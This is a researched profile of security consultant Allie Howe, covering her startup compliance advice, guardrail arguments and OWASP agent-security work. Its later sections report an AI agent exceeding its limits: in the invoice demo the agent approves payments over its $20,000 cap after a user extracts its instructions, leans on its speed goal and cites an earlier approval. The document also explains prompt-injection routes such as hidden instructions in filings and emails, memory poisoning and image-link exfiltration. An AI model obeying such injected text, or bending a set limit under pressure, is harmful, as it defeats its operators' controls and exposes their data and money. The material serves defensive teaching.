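# Allie Howe: career, Growth Cyber and work on AI agent security

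## From software engineering to founding Growth Cyber

Allie Howe is a security practitioner who started out as a software developer. She founded Growth Cyber, a consultancy that advises AI startups on security and compliance, and hosts the podcast *Insecure Agents*. She has led volunteer projects on AI agent security. In June 2026, as Livingstone announced in *Keycard x Insecure Agents*, she joined Keycard, a company that sells identity and access controls for agents.

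By early 2025 companies were giving language models access to databases, websites and internal tools, often before they had worked out how to control what the models did. Large companies had security departments to work on this problem. Howe worked with small ones, where the same few engineers may build the product, answer customers' security questions and decide what the model can access.

### Basic terms

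An AI agent is software in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools. It may query a database, open a web page or hand part of a job to another agent. An agent that goes wrong may already have sent an email or changed a record, while a chatbot would only have produced bad text. In *GenAI agents are so hot right now*, a post for the threat-modelling company IriusRisk, Howe (2025) traced the security problem to agents' growing access and autonomy, and noted that they can even create other agents.

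Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, attributes this to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted outside data. Both reach the model as text. In a direct attack, the user types the malicious text. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants it in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or an uploaded contract, and the user may never see it.

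A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive in charge of a company's security. Many startups cannot afford one, and some hire a virtual CISO, or vCISO, an outsider who leads security part-time.

SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's security controls, which business customers often demand before they buy. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created the framework and based it on five criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives one as of August 1, 2025. A Type 2 report covers how the controls operated over a period. Discourse (2026), a maker of forum software, has one for the twelve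 months to May 31, 2026. Both companies' reports cover only the security criterion. A company that completes SOC 2 receives an auditor's opinion about a system whose boundaries the company itself has described, though people in the trade call this "certification".

Howe volunteers with the Agentic Security Initiative, the part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project that deals with agents. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose volunteers publish guidance on secure software. It describes its tools and education as "free for everyone, everywhere".

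### The path into security

The fullest account of Howe's early career is AI Engineer's *Allie Howe*, a speaker profile from a conference series for people who build with AI. According to the profile, she moved from software development into security engineering, then founded Growth Cyber. It also lists a master's degree in cybersecurity, without a university or year.

In an author biography for Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, Howe described moving from software engineering to overseeing security at a startup "from founding to acquisition". That span is unusual, since many security people join a company that already has customers, habits and a backlog of old mistakes. Someone who is there from the founding has to decide what a very small company should protect, and revise that decision as the company grows. An acquirer then normally has its own questions about security.

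Howe does not name the startup or its buyer, and she gives no dates. It is unclear whether this was the security-engineering job in AI Engineer's profile or a separate one. Her claim may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check how large the company was, what she was responsible for or what the acquirer thought of the startup's security.

Other biographies do little to fill the gap. AI Cyber Magazine's *Summer 2025 Issue* (2025) mentions a software engineering background and a master's degree in cybersecurity, as does the conference organiser SecureWorld in nearly the same words. AI Council's *Allie Howe*, a 2026 conference profile, mentions a background in software and security engineering. Speakers and contributors usually supply these texts themselves, and the shared phrasing suggests that Howe did, so the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. There is no particular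 reason to doubt the outline, but it most likely rests on Howe's own account.

Growth Cyber's founding year is also missing from the public record. IriusRisk lists Howe as the firm's founder beside the post of May 8, 2025, so the consultancy existed by then and may be much older. The podcast also dates from early 2025. For the years before 2025, the record gives the order of Howe's jobs without dates.

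### A lesson about sales

Howe says trust was critical in the startup's "deal cycles", the time between a customer's first interest and a signed contract. She concluded from this that "when done correctly, security is a business enabler."

When a large company wants to buy software from a small one, it is about to hand over data or access to its systems, so its security staff send a questionnaire asking how the seller will protect them. Scout's *Stop stalling enterprise deals on security reviews*, a sales page from an AI company that automates the answers, describes questionnaires of more than a hundred questions, engineers pulled off product work, and weeks of exchanges with security and legal teams. A startup gets through this faster if it already has a SOC 2 report, written policies and somebody who can explain them. Without any of these, it has to put them in place while the customer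 waits, or lose the sale.

Howe was not alone in this conclusion. Arooja (2025), in *Compliance*, an article first published by the audit firm Prescient Security, argued that compliance is more a "growth trigger" than a cost, since it reassures buyers and eases sales. But Scout sells software for answering questionnaires, Prescient sells audits, and Howe was selling advice, so each had a commercial interest in the claim. None of the three gives a count of deals won or lost. Security reviews plausibly delay sales, but it is less clear how much revenue a startup gains by preparing early, and the amount surely depends on its customers. A company that sells a five-dollar app to consumers may never receive a questionnaire.

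The lesson does explain Growth Cyber's approach. Howe described the firm's work as helping teams put security into their technical roadmap and map their engineering controls to compliance frameworks. For example, a startup's engineers may already require a second person to approve every code change, which is a security control even if they don't call it one. Mapping it means finding the SOC 2 requirement it helps to meet, writing the rule down and keeping evidence that people follow it. The founder can then use the same practices to protect the product and satisfy the buyer.

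### What Growth Cyber offered

AI Engineer's *Growth Cyber*, a profile of the firm, lists vCISO services for preparing for SOC 2 and setting up a basic security program. The two overlap a good deal because, before an auditor can give an opinion, the company has to decide which systems the report will cover, who may access customer data, how to remove access when an employee leaves and what to do after a breach. In a startup without a security chief, these decisions tend to fall to an engineer. A vCISO makes them or ensures that someone else does.

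The firm also had a technical newsletter that explained outside research on defences against prompt injection. AI Engineer mentions one defence in particular, which separates the agent that handles untrusted data from the one that drafts responses. For example, the first agent might read a customer's email. It has no tools and can return only a few fixed items, such as the type of request and an order number. The second agent writes the reply from those items without seeing the email. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, the first agent may try to obey it but cannot forward anything, and an order number leaves little room for passing the instruction on. The protection depends on tightly limiting what the first agent can return, because a free-text summary could include the attacker's words.

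Researchers were actively studying defences of this type at the time. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser, Creţu and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents*, proposed patterns for building agents with "provable resistance to prompt injection". Their team included people from Google, Microsoft, IBM and ETH Zurich. The founder of a small startup is unlikely to read such a paper as soon as it comes out, so a newsletter that turns the idea into something an engineer could build is clearly useful, and it is also good advertising for a consultancy.

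### Inside a gap assessment

In 2025, the newsletter offered Growth Cyber's more specialised product, the AI Security Gap Assessment. It combined vulnerability scanning of a company's codebase with manual review against OWASP's guidance on agentic threats and on large language models. A startup would need both because scanning and manual review look for different faults.

A legal-research tool might have a single agent that summarises the court filings users upload. Hackread's *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection*, written by the head of AI engineering at a company in this business, describes the risk. The agents work with privileged client material, and they also read contracts and filings that nobody at the company wrote. Security people call the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". With all three in place, an attacker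 could put an instruction in a filing that makes the agent send out client material.

The scanner, which runs first, would report faults that any web application can have, such as a software library with a published flaw, a password left in a file, or a database query built from raw user input. But it may well pass code that gives the full text of a filing to the model and then carries out whatever action the model's output specifies. Each line of that code does what the programmer intended, but a stranger could put instructions to the model in the filing.

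Finding that requires a person to follow the text through the product. The reviewer would start with everything that can reach the model and ask who could have written it. This includes uploaded filings, file names, search results and the agent's saved notes. If the agent reads notes it saved in an earlier session, a single bad document can keep influencing its work long after the user has deleted it, which is called memory poisoning.

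The reviewer would next check which tools the agent can use and what permissions they have. An agent that summarises one filing doesn't need to search every client's folder, but a developer in a hurry may have connected it through the application's own database account, which can read them all. The reviewer would also look for ways data could leave the system, some of which are easy to miss. If the tool displays images in its summaries, an injected instruction could make the agent write an image link with confidential text in the address, and the user's browser would send that text to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. The reviewer would also want to know whether the logs show which user the agent was working for when it opened a given file.

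A reviewer in 2025 could use *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, which the OWASP Gen AI Security Project released that February, as a checklist. OWASP's first list of the top ten risks for agents came out only around December, when Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) highlighted two of them, goal hijacking and tool misuse. The list therefore probably played no part in the original offer.

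The useful result of all this is a list of gaps and repairs. At the company in the Hackread article, an agent that summarises an uploaded filing can read only that document and has no open channel to the public internet, so a hidden instruction cannot make it send data out. The model might still obey the instruction and write a misleading summary, so a careful assessor would tell the client that the repair only limits what an attack can achieve.

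### Scout, and what a client's credit is worth

The only client on record by name is Scout, the same company that sells answers to security questionnaires. Scout's *Automate sales workflows without bugging your dev team* describes its wider business, AI agents that prepare sales meetings, draft responses to requests for proposals and gather information on competitors, using material from a customer's Slack, Notion, Confluence and technical documents. Because it asks for that much access, Scout can expect detailed questions from its own buyers, especially as those it lists include software companies such as Modal and Deno.

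According to AI Engineer, Scout calls Howe its vCISO and gives her part of the credit for its SOC 2 certification and for making the company more secure. Scout advertises in its sales material that it is "SOC2 Type II compliant", but does not name Howe or the auditor there.

If AI Engineer has reported it correctly, the credit is decent evidence that Howe did the work she advertised for Scout, a real company with demanding customers, and that Scout was pleased enough to say so. It is much weaker evidence of how good the work was. Scout's engineers must have built many of the controls themselves, and an outsider can't separate their share from Howe's or know how Scout would have fared with a different adviser. Satisfied clients are also the ones who give credit, so a single named example doesn't show whether Scout was typical.

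The SOC 2 result also has limits. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns that some audit partners take a templated approach that may not reflect a company's complexities. KPMG sells audits and has an interest in drawing this distinction, but the problem is real, since companies choose and pay their own auditors. Outsiders often cannot read the result either. Discourse's report, for example, is restricted to management, customers and other parties with sufficient knowledge of the service. The SOC 2 criteria are also general and include no set test for prompt injection. A company could get a clean opinion on its access reviews and incident plan while its agent remained easy to hijack, which is presumably why Growth Cyber sold a separate assessment for AI products. The findings of such an assessment, together with someone else's later test of whether the repairs held, would be better evidence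 of Howe's skill.

Other clients remain unnamed. SecureWorld's biography lists Howe's employer as "Confidential", which may reflect an agreement with a client or a personal preference. Howe also appears to have done advisory work beyond the startups. According to the biography in AI Cyber Magazine's *Fall Edition*, Howe has worked with unnamed "leading analysts" on reports about AI security vendors. In an article in the same issue, Howe disclosed collaborating on SAIL, a framework for securing AI systems that the vendor Pillar Security created in 2025. The disclosure matters because the article discusses SAIL as one of the frameworks that startups might choose.

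## Howe's advice to AI startups on security and compliance

Howe set out her general advice in a conference talk and two opinion articles, all from 2025. In the talk, *How to Build Trustworthy AI*, given at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Howe (2025) told developers that a trustworthy product needs both AI security and AI safety. She defines security as protecting an AI application from harm by the outside world, and safety as protecting the world from harm by the application. It was a security problem when a user got a car dealer's chatbot to offer a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar in 2023, whereas a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb is a safety problem.

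Researchers often use "AI safety" more broadly, to include the risk that people lose control of very capable systems. Howe's narrower meaning suits a product team, although one incident can involve both kinds of harm. Shortly before the talk, Epic Games had put a talking Darth Vader into the game Fortnite, and players manipulated the character into making racist and homophobic remarks that insulted people. A developer doesn't have to decide which label applies, because the same check on the character's lines could catch either problem.

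### Checks before release

Howe divided the work into building, testing and deploying. At the build stage, a startup may download a model that somebody else trained. Some model file formats can hold program code as well as the model's numbers. With pickle, a common Python format, that code runs as soon as someone loads the file. Howe showed an example in which the hidden code printed the user's cloud credentials. She recommended ModelScan, a free tool from the security company Protect AI that checks a file for unsafe operations before anyone loads it.

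This advice is sensible and cheap to follow for a company that downloads models. Many startups instead send requests to a model that OpenAI or another provider runs. For them, the more useful parts of this stage are recording which models they depend on and looking for passwords in data scientists' notebooks, which ordinary code checks may not cover. Howe told the audience that "DevSecOps is out", referring to the usual practice of building security checks into software development. That was an exaggeration, since ModelScan can run as part of those checks, according to AI Engineer's written account of the talk.

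The test stage is red teaming, in which testers try to hijack the application, ask it for dangerous instructions and try to draw out biased answers. Howe also suggested using the results to choose between models. If several models get the same question and one gives a very different answer, it may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone built in deliberately. This is a weak test, because a different answer is only a reason to investigate further, and a well-made backdoor would have no effect until a question contained its trigger.

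### Why Howe would pay for guardrails first

If a startup could invest in only one area, Howe would choose the deploy stage, where guardrails check the model's inputs and outputs. She argued that red teaming is slow and can become expensive if the company has to retrain a model afterwards. A developer can usually add a guardrail with an extra API call or a Python module. The guardrail also checks the product's real traffic, and its vendor can keep up with new attacks while the startup works on its product.

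These are mainly arguments about cost and convenience. Howe gave no figures for how many failures either method prevents. The cost of retraining also matters less than she implied, because a startup that rents its model usually fixes faults another way, such as by removing one of the agent's tools. Howe herself recommended using red-team results to decide what the guardrails should block, so a startup that buys guardrails without testing has to guess the settings. Her order makes most sense for a company whose product is already live with no protection. Even then, an afternoon of testing by its own engineers would probably improve the settings.

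### The clinical-trial agent

Howe's most detailed example was a group of agents that match patients with clinical trials for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The agents find studies on the web, search a patient database and list suitable patients for each trial. They should not answer questions about individual patients or change anyone's record.

Howe asked the system to change one patient's FVC, a measure of breathing capacity, to 50 percent. A general filter for harmful content might well let this through, since the request is polite and sounds like routine medical work. But a false figure could put a patient on the list for the wrong trial. Howe had therefore set up a custom guardrail in a product from Pillar Security that restricted the topic of changing patient data and related keywords. The guardrail matched the request to the restricted topic and blocked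 it before the agents could act on it.

As AI Engineer's account points out, this was a blocked prompt, not a database permission. The guardrail has to recognise a forbidden request from its wording, so it may miss one that is phrased unusually. It may also miss instructions on web pages the agents read, unless it checks those pages too. If the agents use a read-only database account, the database will refuse every change, however anyone phrases the request. Matching patients to trials requires only reading, so the agents could still do it. They could also still reveal a patient's details, so a guardrail on their answers would remain useful. According to AI Engineer, Howe put more emphasis in later talks on limiting what agents can access.

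Howe then showed how a startup could use the guardrail to reassure customers. She added an entry to a risk register, a company's list of things that could go wrong, for the risk that a harmful or off-topic answer damages the company's reputation. In Vanta, a tool for managing compliance evidence, she created a custom control for validating AI outputs and submitted evidence for it. The startup can then display the control in its trust center, a web page where buyers look up a company's security measures. Howe hoped this might spare a startup from having to answer a 200-question security questionnaire.

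Such a page shows a buyer that the startup has thought about the risk and installed a check. But the startup wrote the control and chose the evidence itself, and the buyer still doesn't know how often the guardrail fails. Test results would be more convincing, such as how many forbidden requests the startup tried and how many got through.

### Which guardrails to buy, and where to put them

In "Are LLM Guardrails a Commodity?", published in the summer 2025 issue of AI Cyber Magazine, Howe discussed which guardrails are worth paying extra for. She counted four as standard: checks for personal information, toxic language, secrets such as access keys, and prompt attacks. Most specialist vendors sell these, as do some platforms for measuring the quality of a model's answers. Howe thought they were a good start for a company that has no guardrails.

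Custom guardrails, by contrast, depend on a product's purpose. Besides rules like the one for patient records, Howe gave the example of a Tesla chatbot that should not recommend a Toyota. No attacker is involved, but Howe argued that a product that gives irrelevant answers won't earn money, so the same tool can serve both security and sales.

Howe thought the best guardrails came from specialist security companies with strong research teams, though she gave no test results to support this. She also acknowledged that vendors price most of these products for large companies. A startup with little money would therefore probably have to begin with standard checks and write a few rules of its own.

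Howe also compared three places to put a guardrail. One at the network gateway is easy to add to an existing security product, but it monitors only what enters and leaves. If an agent makes five tool calls and goes wrong on the third, the developer sees the bad answer but not the step that caused it. Howe said a guardrail in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can monitor every step, but she noted that this carries some risk and that some customers are reluctant to install one there. The third option is to wrap each call to the model in a check. This is simple to set up and shows individual steps, but each added check may slow the product down.

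Howe did not recommend one option, and said the choice depends on budget and confidence in the vendor. In the talk, however, she preferred to work close to the model. She placed checks just before and after the language model that writes the lines for Fortnite's Vader, based on a guess at how the character worked. She said an earlier check could save Epic the cost of processing speech it was going to reject. Delay matters a lot for a voice character because a player will notice a long pause before each reply.

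### Guardrails and determined attackers

Sander Schulhoff, a researcher who has run prompt injection competitions, argued that the guardrails companies buy do not work in a December 2025 interview for Lenny's Newsletter, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*. He thought serious harm had been rare only because agents could not yet do much damage.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* gives a technical reason to doubt guardrails. A guardrail often relies on a smaller model than the one it protects, so it may fail to interpret an instruction that the larger model can follow. Using an equally powerful model for the check would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat's engineers compared guardrails to the firewalls that filter traffic to websites, which can catch known attacks but do not make a badly built application secure. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail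 Trap* (2025) also warned that relying on guardrails alone creates a "false sense of security". Schulhoff, who teaches a course on red teaming, and Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, both have something to gain from this view, but Red Hat's technical point does not depend on trusting either.

Howe agreed with the critics about the underlying weakness, writing in the summer article that a language model "will never be bulletproof" against prompt injection because the vulnerability comes from how such models work. She concluded that companies should put guardrails in front of the model. Howe did not address whether a guardrail that is itself a language model may have some of the same weakness.

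How useful a guardrail is depends heavily on who is sending the requests. The people using a trial-matching tool are mostly staff, who might occasionally ask for something it shouldn't do. A guardrail would be useful there if it stopped about 95 of every 100 such requests. But an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. A startup can reasonably use guardrails against mistakes and casual misuse, but it should set an agent's permissions assuming the guardrail will eventually fail. Howe's talk did not make clear that permissions should therefore come before guardrails for an agent that can change records or send data.

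### Controls first, frameworks afterwards

By late 2025 Howe thought AI security had too many frameworks, and that none had become the accepted proof that a product is trustworthy. She compared four of them in "Nobody Cares If You're Compliant", an article for the fall edition of AI Cyber Magazine. The times, costs and numbers of controls below are her figures.

| Framework | Purpose | Who checks compliance | Limits, by Howe's account |
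|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International standard for managing AI systems | External auditor | Takes about 4 to 9 months; audits can cost more than $20,000 |
| NIST AI RMF | US framework for identifying and managing AI risks | The company itself | Heavy on documents; depends on the company's skill at finding its own risks |
| HITRUST | Combined controls for heavily regulated industries, with two AI assessments | The company for one assessment, an outside assessor for the other | The 44 AI security controls may not cover threats at every stage of development |
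| SAIL | Pillar's guide to threats and technical controls, from planning to monitoring | The company itself | No governing body |

Howe advised startups to start with the product. In her approach, a team first reviews its architecture, looks for threats at the build, test and deploy stages, and adds the controls that make sense. Only after that, it maps those controls to the frameworks that its customers require or that fit what it has already built, and fills the remaining gaps. She cited Steven Vandenburg, a security architect at the health-care analytics company Cotiviti, who told her on her podcast that his company had combined HITRUST with SAIL.

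This order makes sense because a team that begins with a framework may spend months writing policies while its agent still has permission to change every patient record. But Howe's method requires someone who can recognise the threats, and a startup without such a person may need a framework as a checklist, or a consultant like Howe. The two approaches also overlap, since ISO 42001 itself begins with a risk assessment, as Howe noted.

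The title overstates the article's argument. Howe accepted that some customers insist on particular frameworks, and said only that most care more about whether they can trust the product. She based this on what she had seen in her own work. Startups also paid her firm for help with SOC 2, which they probably wouldn't have done if nobody cared about compliance.

Howe's ties to Pillar matter here as well. She collaborated on SAIL, and in the talk she demonstrated Pillar's product and said she used it in her work, though she mentioned that there were other products. In the fall article she described specific weaknesses in the other three frameworks, but for SAIL she noted only that it has no governing body and that companies assess themselves. Her disclosure about SAIL does not mention any payment, and her advice to build controls first does not depend on Pillar. But a startup should also ask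 someone without these ties when choosing a guardrail product or judging SAIL.

### The legal examples

Howe told developers that they would probably be responsible for whatever their AI applications did wrong. Both legal examples she used in the talk have problems.

One was an unnamed company that had collected faces from the web. Howe said the EU had fined it about 20 million under the EU AI Act. The closest match is Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined it €20 million in October 2022 and added €5.2 million in April 2023, when it had sent no proof of compliance, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition*. CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Howe may instead have meant one of the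 €20 million fines that the Greek and Italian authorities had already imposed on Clearview, according to *French DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*. The AI Act took effect only in August 2024, so it cannot have been the basis for any of these fines.

The mistake is understandable, because the AI Act now bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, but it could mislead a startup. The French authority applied the GDPR to a company with no office in the EU because its software built profiles of people who live there. An American startup that collects personal data from the web may have to follow European privacy law, whatever the AI Act requires.

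Howe's other example was the radio host Mark Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. Howe said that OpenAI won "simply because" ChatGPT warns of mistakes and users have to be careful. But the Georgia court gave three reasons in its order of May 19, 2025, as the law professor Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since Riehl had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

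The court did not rule that users are responsible for false answers, and Walters had not sued Riehl, the user who received the answer. OpenAI's terms do tell users to check what ChatGPT produces, as AEI, an American think tank, points out, but Walters was not the user in this case. A startup that offers a chatbot to the public is in OpenAI's position, and OpenAI won, so the comparison favours startups. The ruling should not reassure them much, though, because the facts of Walters's case were unusually weak. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects harder cases when people rely more on an answer or spread it further, and doubts that warnings will always count for as much.

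A Canadian case supports Howe's conclusion much better. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said customers could apply within 90 days of getting the ticket, even after travelling. Air Canada argued it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

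Other courts do not have to follow the small-claims decision against Air Canada, but a startup whose chatbot tells customers about the company's prices or refunds is in much the same position as the airline. Unlike Riehl, who did not believe what ChatGPT told him, Jake Moffatt reasonably relied on the Air Canada chatbot's answer and lost money.

Howe cited the Air Canada case in her summer article as one example of the need for guardrails. But none of the four standard guardrails would have caught the mistake, because the answer contained no personal data, abuse or secrets, and nobody had attacked the chatbot. The answer also linked to the page with the correct policy. To prevent such an error, a company would need a custom check that compares answers about refunds with its current rules.

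## OWASP work: hackathons, FinBot and a demonstration agent

Alongside her consulting, Howe volunteered for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, where she worked mainly on code and exercises for developers. OWASP had published its first list of the ten main risks of language-model applications in 2023. The list also applies to agents, because they contain language models, but the OWASP Gen AI Security Project decided that it didn't fully cover the risks of software that can act. The project therefore set up the initiative to write guidance for agents.

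### From language-model risks to agent risks

The older list already included "excessive agency" as a risk, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. The initiative's first guide, from February 2025, covered in more detail what an attacker could do with these. The December edition, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), describes an agent's memory and tools as two key routes for attack.

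The guide also describes the "confused deputy", an agent with more access than the person using it. An employee who cannot open the salary database might get the figures by asking an agent that can. Restricting each tool separately does not always prevent this, because the agent may fetch confidential data with one tool and then include it in an answer to the user. The guide relies on the older list for some familiar problems, such as false documents in a database that the model searches, so a developer needs both.

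By December the guide listed 17 threats, a lot for a small team to work through. That month the initiative released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), linked six of the ten entries to named incidents or exploits.

| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's instructions replace the agent's task |
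| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with access it should not have |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or agent brings in harmful content |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False content in the agent's memory affects later decisions |
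| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own |

The entries overlap in practice. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a version of the EchoLeak attack in which an attacker sends a company an email with hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the thread, the agent sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. The attacker has hijacked the agent's goal, and the agent has misused its email tool with the employee's permissions.

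### Howe's roles and the credits

In her talks, Howe gave her title in the initiative as Lead for Developer Engagement. OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* lists her among seven workstream leads but does not specify which workstream she led. OWASP's *Open Agentic Workshop* credits her with the work on insecure code examples, though it misspells her surname as "Howell". In January 2026 Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the initiative, showed her as one of its nine core team members.

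The December edition of OWASP's threat guide lists Howe as a contributor and gives her company's name as "Cyber Growth". It labels twelve other contributors "core", including Helen Oakley, with whom Howe created the FinBot exercise. Howe may have joined the core team after the first edition, or the label may refer only to work on that guide. The credits do not show who wrote which part.

The launch post for the Top 10 names Sotiropoulos as chair, Katz as co-lead and Del Rosario as a co-lead of the initiative. It thanks the other contributors as a group and does not mention Howe. She may have helped, but there is no good basis for attributing any of the Top 10's text to her. Her part in the code samples, hackathons and demonstrations is much clearer.

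### The New York hackathon

On April 1, 2025, the initiative held a hackathon in New York and invited people to build insecure agents, "knowingly or unknowingly". The participants, who included students and senior technical architects, had two hours. Two security companies, Pensar and SplxAI, scanned the code and matched the faults to OWASP's guidance. The OWASP Gen AI Security Project then published three common findings, each with an example.

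One entry used several agents to find clinical trials on the web and match them to patients in a local database. The code passed the user's request to the agents without checking it, so they would edit a patient's record if asked, although their job was only to find matches. OWASP classed this as goal manipulation and attributed it to the unchecked prompt. As with Howe's ALS example, read-only access to the database would also have prevented such edits.

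Another agent summarised text that users gave it. It kept each user's past conversations under their user ID in a global dictionary, which the whole program shared. Anyone who guessed another person's ID could submit false text under it. The agent would add a summary of that text to the other person's entry, where it could affect later answers. This is memory poisoning, but it relies on an old fault in web software, in which a developer lets users state who they are without proving it. Taking the ID from a secure login would stop this particular attack.

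The example of tool misuse was an agent that wrote and ran SQL, the language for querying and changing databases. One of its tools asked a language model to improve a query and then ran the result without checking it. If the model misread a request or followed a malicious one, it could delete records. Web developers usually prevent this by writing the query in advance and letting users fill in only the values. That doesn't help when a model writes the whole query, so the developer has to limit what the database account can do or reject any command that does more than read.

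OWASP concluded that it was "incredibly easy to write an insecure agent". This is believable, but the hackathon is weak evidence for it, because the organisers had asked for insecure agents. OWASP called the three findings prevalent without reporting how many agents people built, how many had each fault or how many faults were deliberate. Ordinary web applications written in two hours would probably have plenty of faults too. The scanning companies had an interest in showing that their products found problems. OWASP did not report whether anyone confirmed the results by attacking the agents.

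### The code collection and DEF CON

The hackathon was more useful as a source of teaching material. Howe's insecure code project collected small agents with deliberate faults to show developers what a vulnerability looks like in code. OWASP's *Insecure Agent Samples* covers LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, OpenAI Swarm and Amazon Bedrock Agents, all frameworks or services for building agents. A developer who uses one of them can compare the sample with their own code, which is easier than working from a general warning about tool misuse, especially for someone who has never worked in security.

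Howe hosted a second hackathon on August 8, 2025, at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. Participants saw a demonstration of FinBot and then built their own insecure agents. According to OWASP, Howe and Oakley were to help them understand the threats, and staff from the same two scanning companies would check their code. The best entries would go into the code collection. OWASP's registration page lists 100 attendees, though this may be a count of registrations. OWASP's list of hackathon winners includes only the three from New York.

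### FinBot

FinBot is a capture-the-flag exercise, a practice system in which players look for planted weaknesses. OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* names Howe and Oakley, a security executive at the software company SAP, as its creators and workstream leaders. It calls FinBot the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", after OWASP's deliberately insecure online shop for people learning to test web applications.

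The first version simulated an AI assistant that processed invoices from a company's suppliers. Oakley and Howe's *OWASP Agentic AI CTF* (2025) offered a single challenge, goal manipulation, in which the player tried to get the assistant to approve an invoice against its rules. Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026), a scan of the code, found that the spending limits were only in the model's instructions and that the approval code never checked the amount. This would be a serious fault in a real payment system, but the exercise was designed around it.

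When the Top 10 came out in December 2025, OWASP (2025) listed FinBot as its reference application for practising agent security. By April 2026 FinBot had grown into a platform with several agents that take on new suppliers, look for fraud, process invoices and send messages. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* describes attacks that a single chatbot could not show. False data from one supplier can reach the agents that administrators use, or affect another supplier. A player can also tamper with a tool's description, which an agent reads to learn what the tool does.

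At a workshop that month, Oakley and Modalavalasa (2026), in *OWASP FinBot Lab*, used a version with six agents and five tool servers. In one exercise, the website lets suppliers see only their own files, but the chat agent can reach everyone's because its storage tool lacks that check. The workshop taught that rules in a prompt are "guidelines, not enforcement", and in the final exercise participants add a guardrail that inspects each tool call before it runs and blocks an invoice approval.

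Other people appear to have led most of this later work. According to OWASP's undated page for FinBot contributors, Oakley started the workstream and drives its mission. Sai Modalavalasa, chief architect at the AI security company Straiker, guides its architecture and technical vision. Abigail Dede Okley manages the project, and Carolina Steadham is responsible for quality. The page lists Howe as "Keeper of the Spark", a co-initiator who keeps up the spirit of the mission and cheers on the community.

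This sounds like a supporting role, with little day-to-day management or technical design. Modalavalasa also presents FinBot at other events, for example in the session *OWASP FinBot CTF*. Howe helped create the first version and start the project, but it would be a mistake to credit her with designing the 2026 platform.

### The invoice agent

FinBot inspired a smaller demonstration that Howe gave at the AI Agent Security Summit. In *Agentic Threats*, Howe (2025) showed an agent that approved or rejected invoices, with a limit of $20,000 and a goal of processing them quickly.

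Howe first submitted a $21,000 invoice, which was $1,000 over the limit. The agent refused it, and refused again when she argued. She then asked about its instructions and how it made decisions. Once she knew that it had a speed goal, she pressured it to act quickly, and it approved the invoice.

Next she submitted an invoice for $21,500, which the agent also refused at first. It approved the invoice after she reminded it of the one it had just approved. Each approval could then help justify another, and Howe joked that the limit no longer existed.

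The attack worked because the limit and the speed goal were both instructions to the model, and a user could influence how much weight the model gave each one. Howe classed the first approval as goal manipulation, helped by a leak of the agent's instructions. She also mentioned prompt injection, though she called this "a bit of a stretch".

She called the second approval memory poisoning. The example is unusual because the agent correctly remembered approving an invoice above the limit. But OWASP's threat guide includes a similar case, in which someone keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent expense claims until the agent accepts them as normal. In both cases, the harm comes from the agent treating an earlier mistake as a precedent.

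Howe's slides show one successful attack, but not how often it worked or whether other models would have resisted it. A language model may answer the same request differently on another run, so the demonstration is of little use for estimating how common such failures are. It is still good evidence against relying on the prompt to enforce a payment limit, which has to hold every time.

### What a check in code would do

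A fixed check in the approval code, limiting payments to $20,000, would have blocked both invoices, which were for $21,000 and $21,500. Howe could still have persuaded the model to request approval, but the conversation could not have changed the result of the check.

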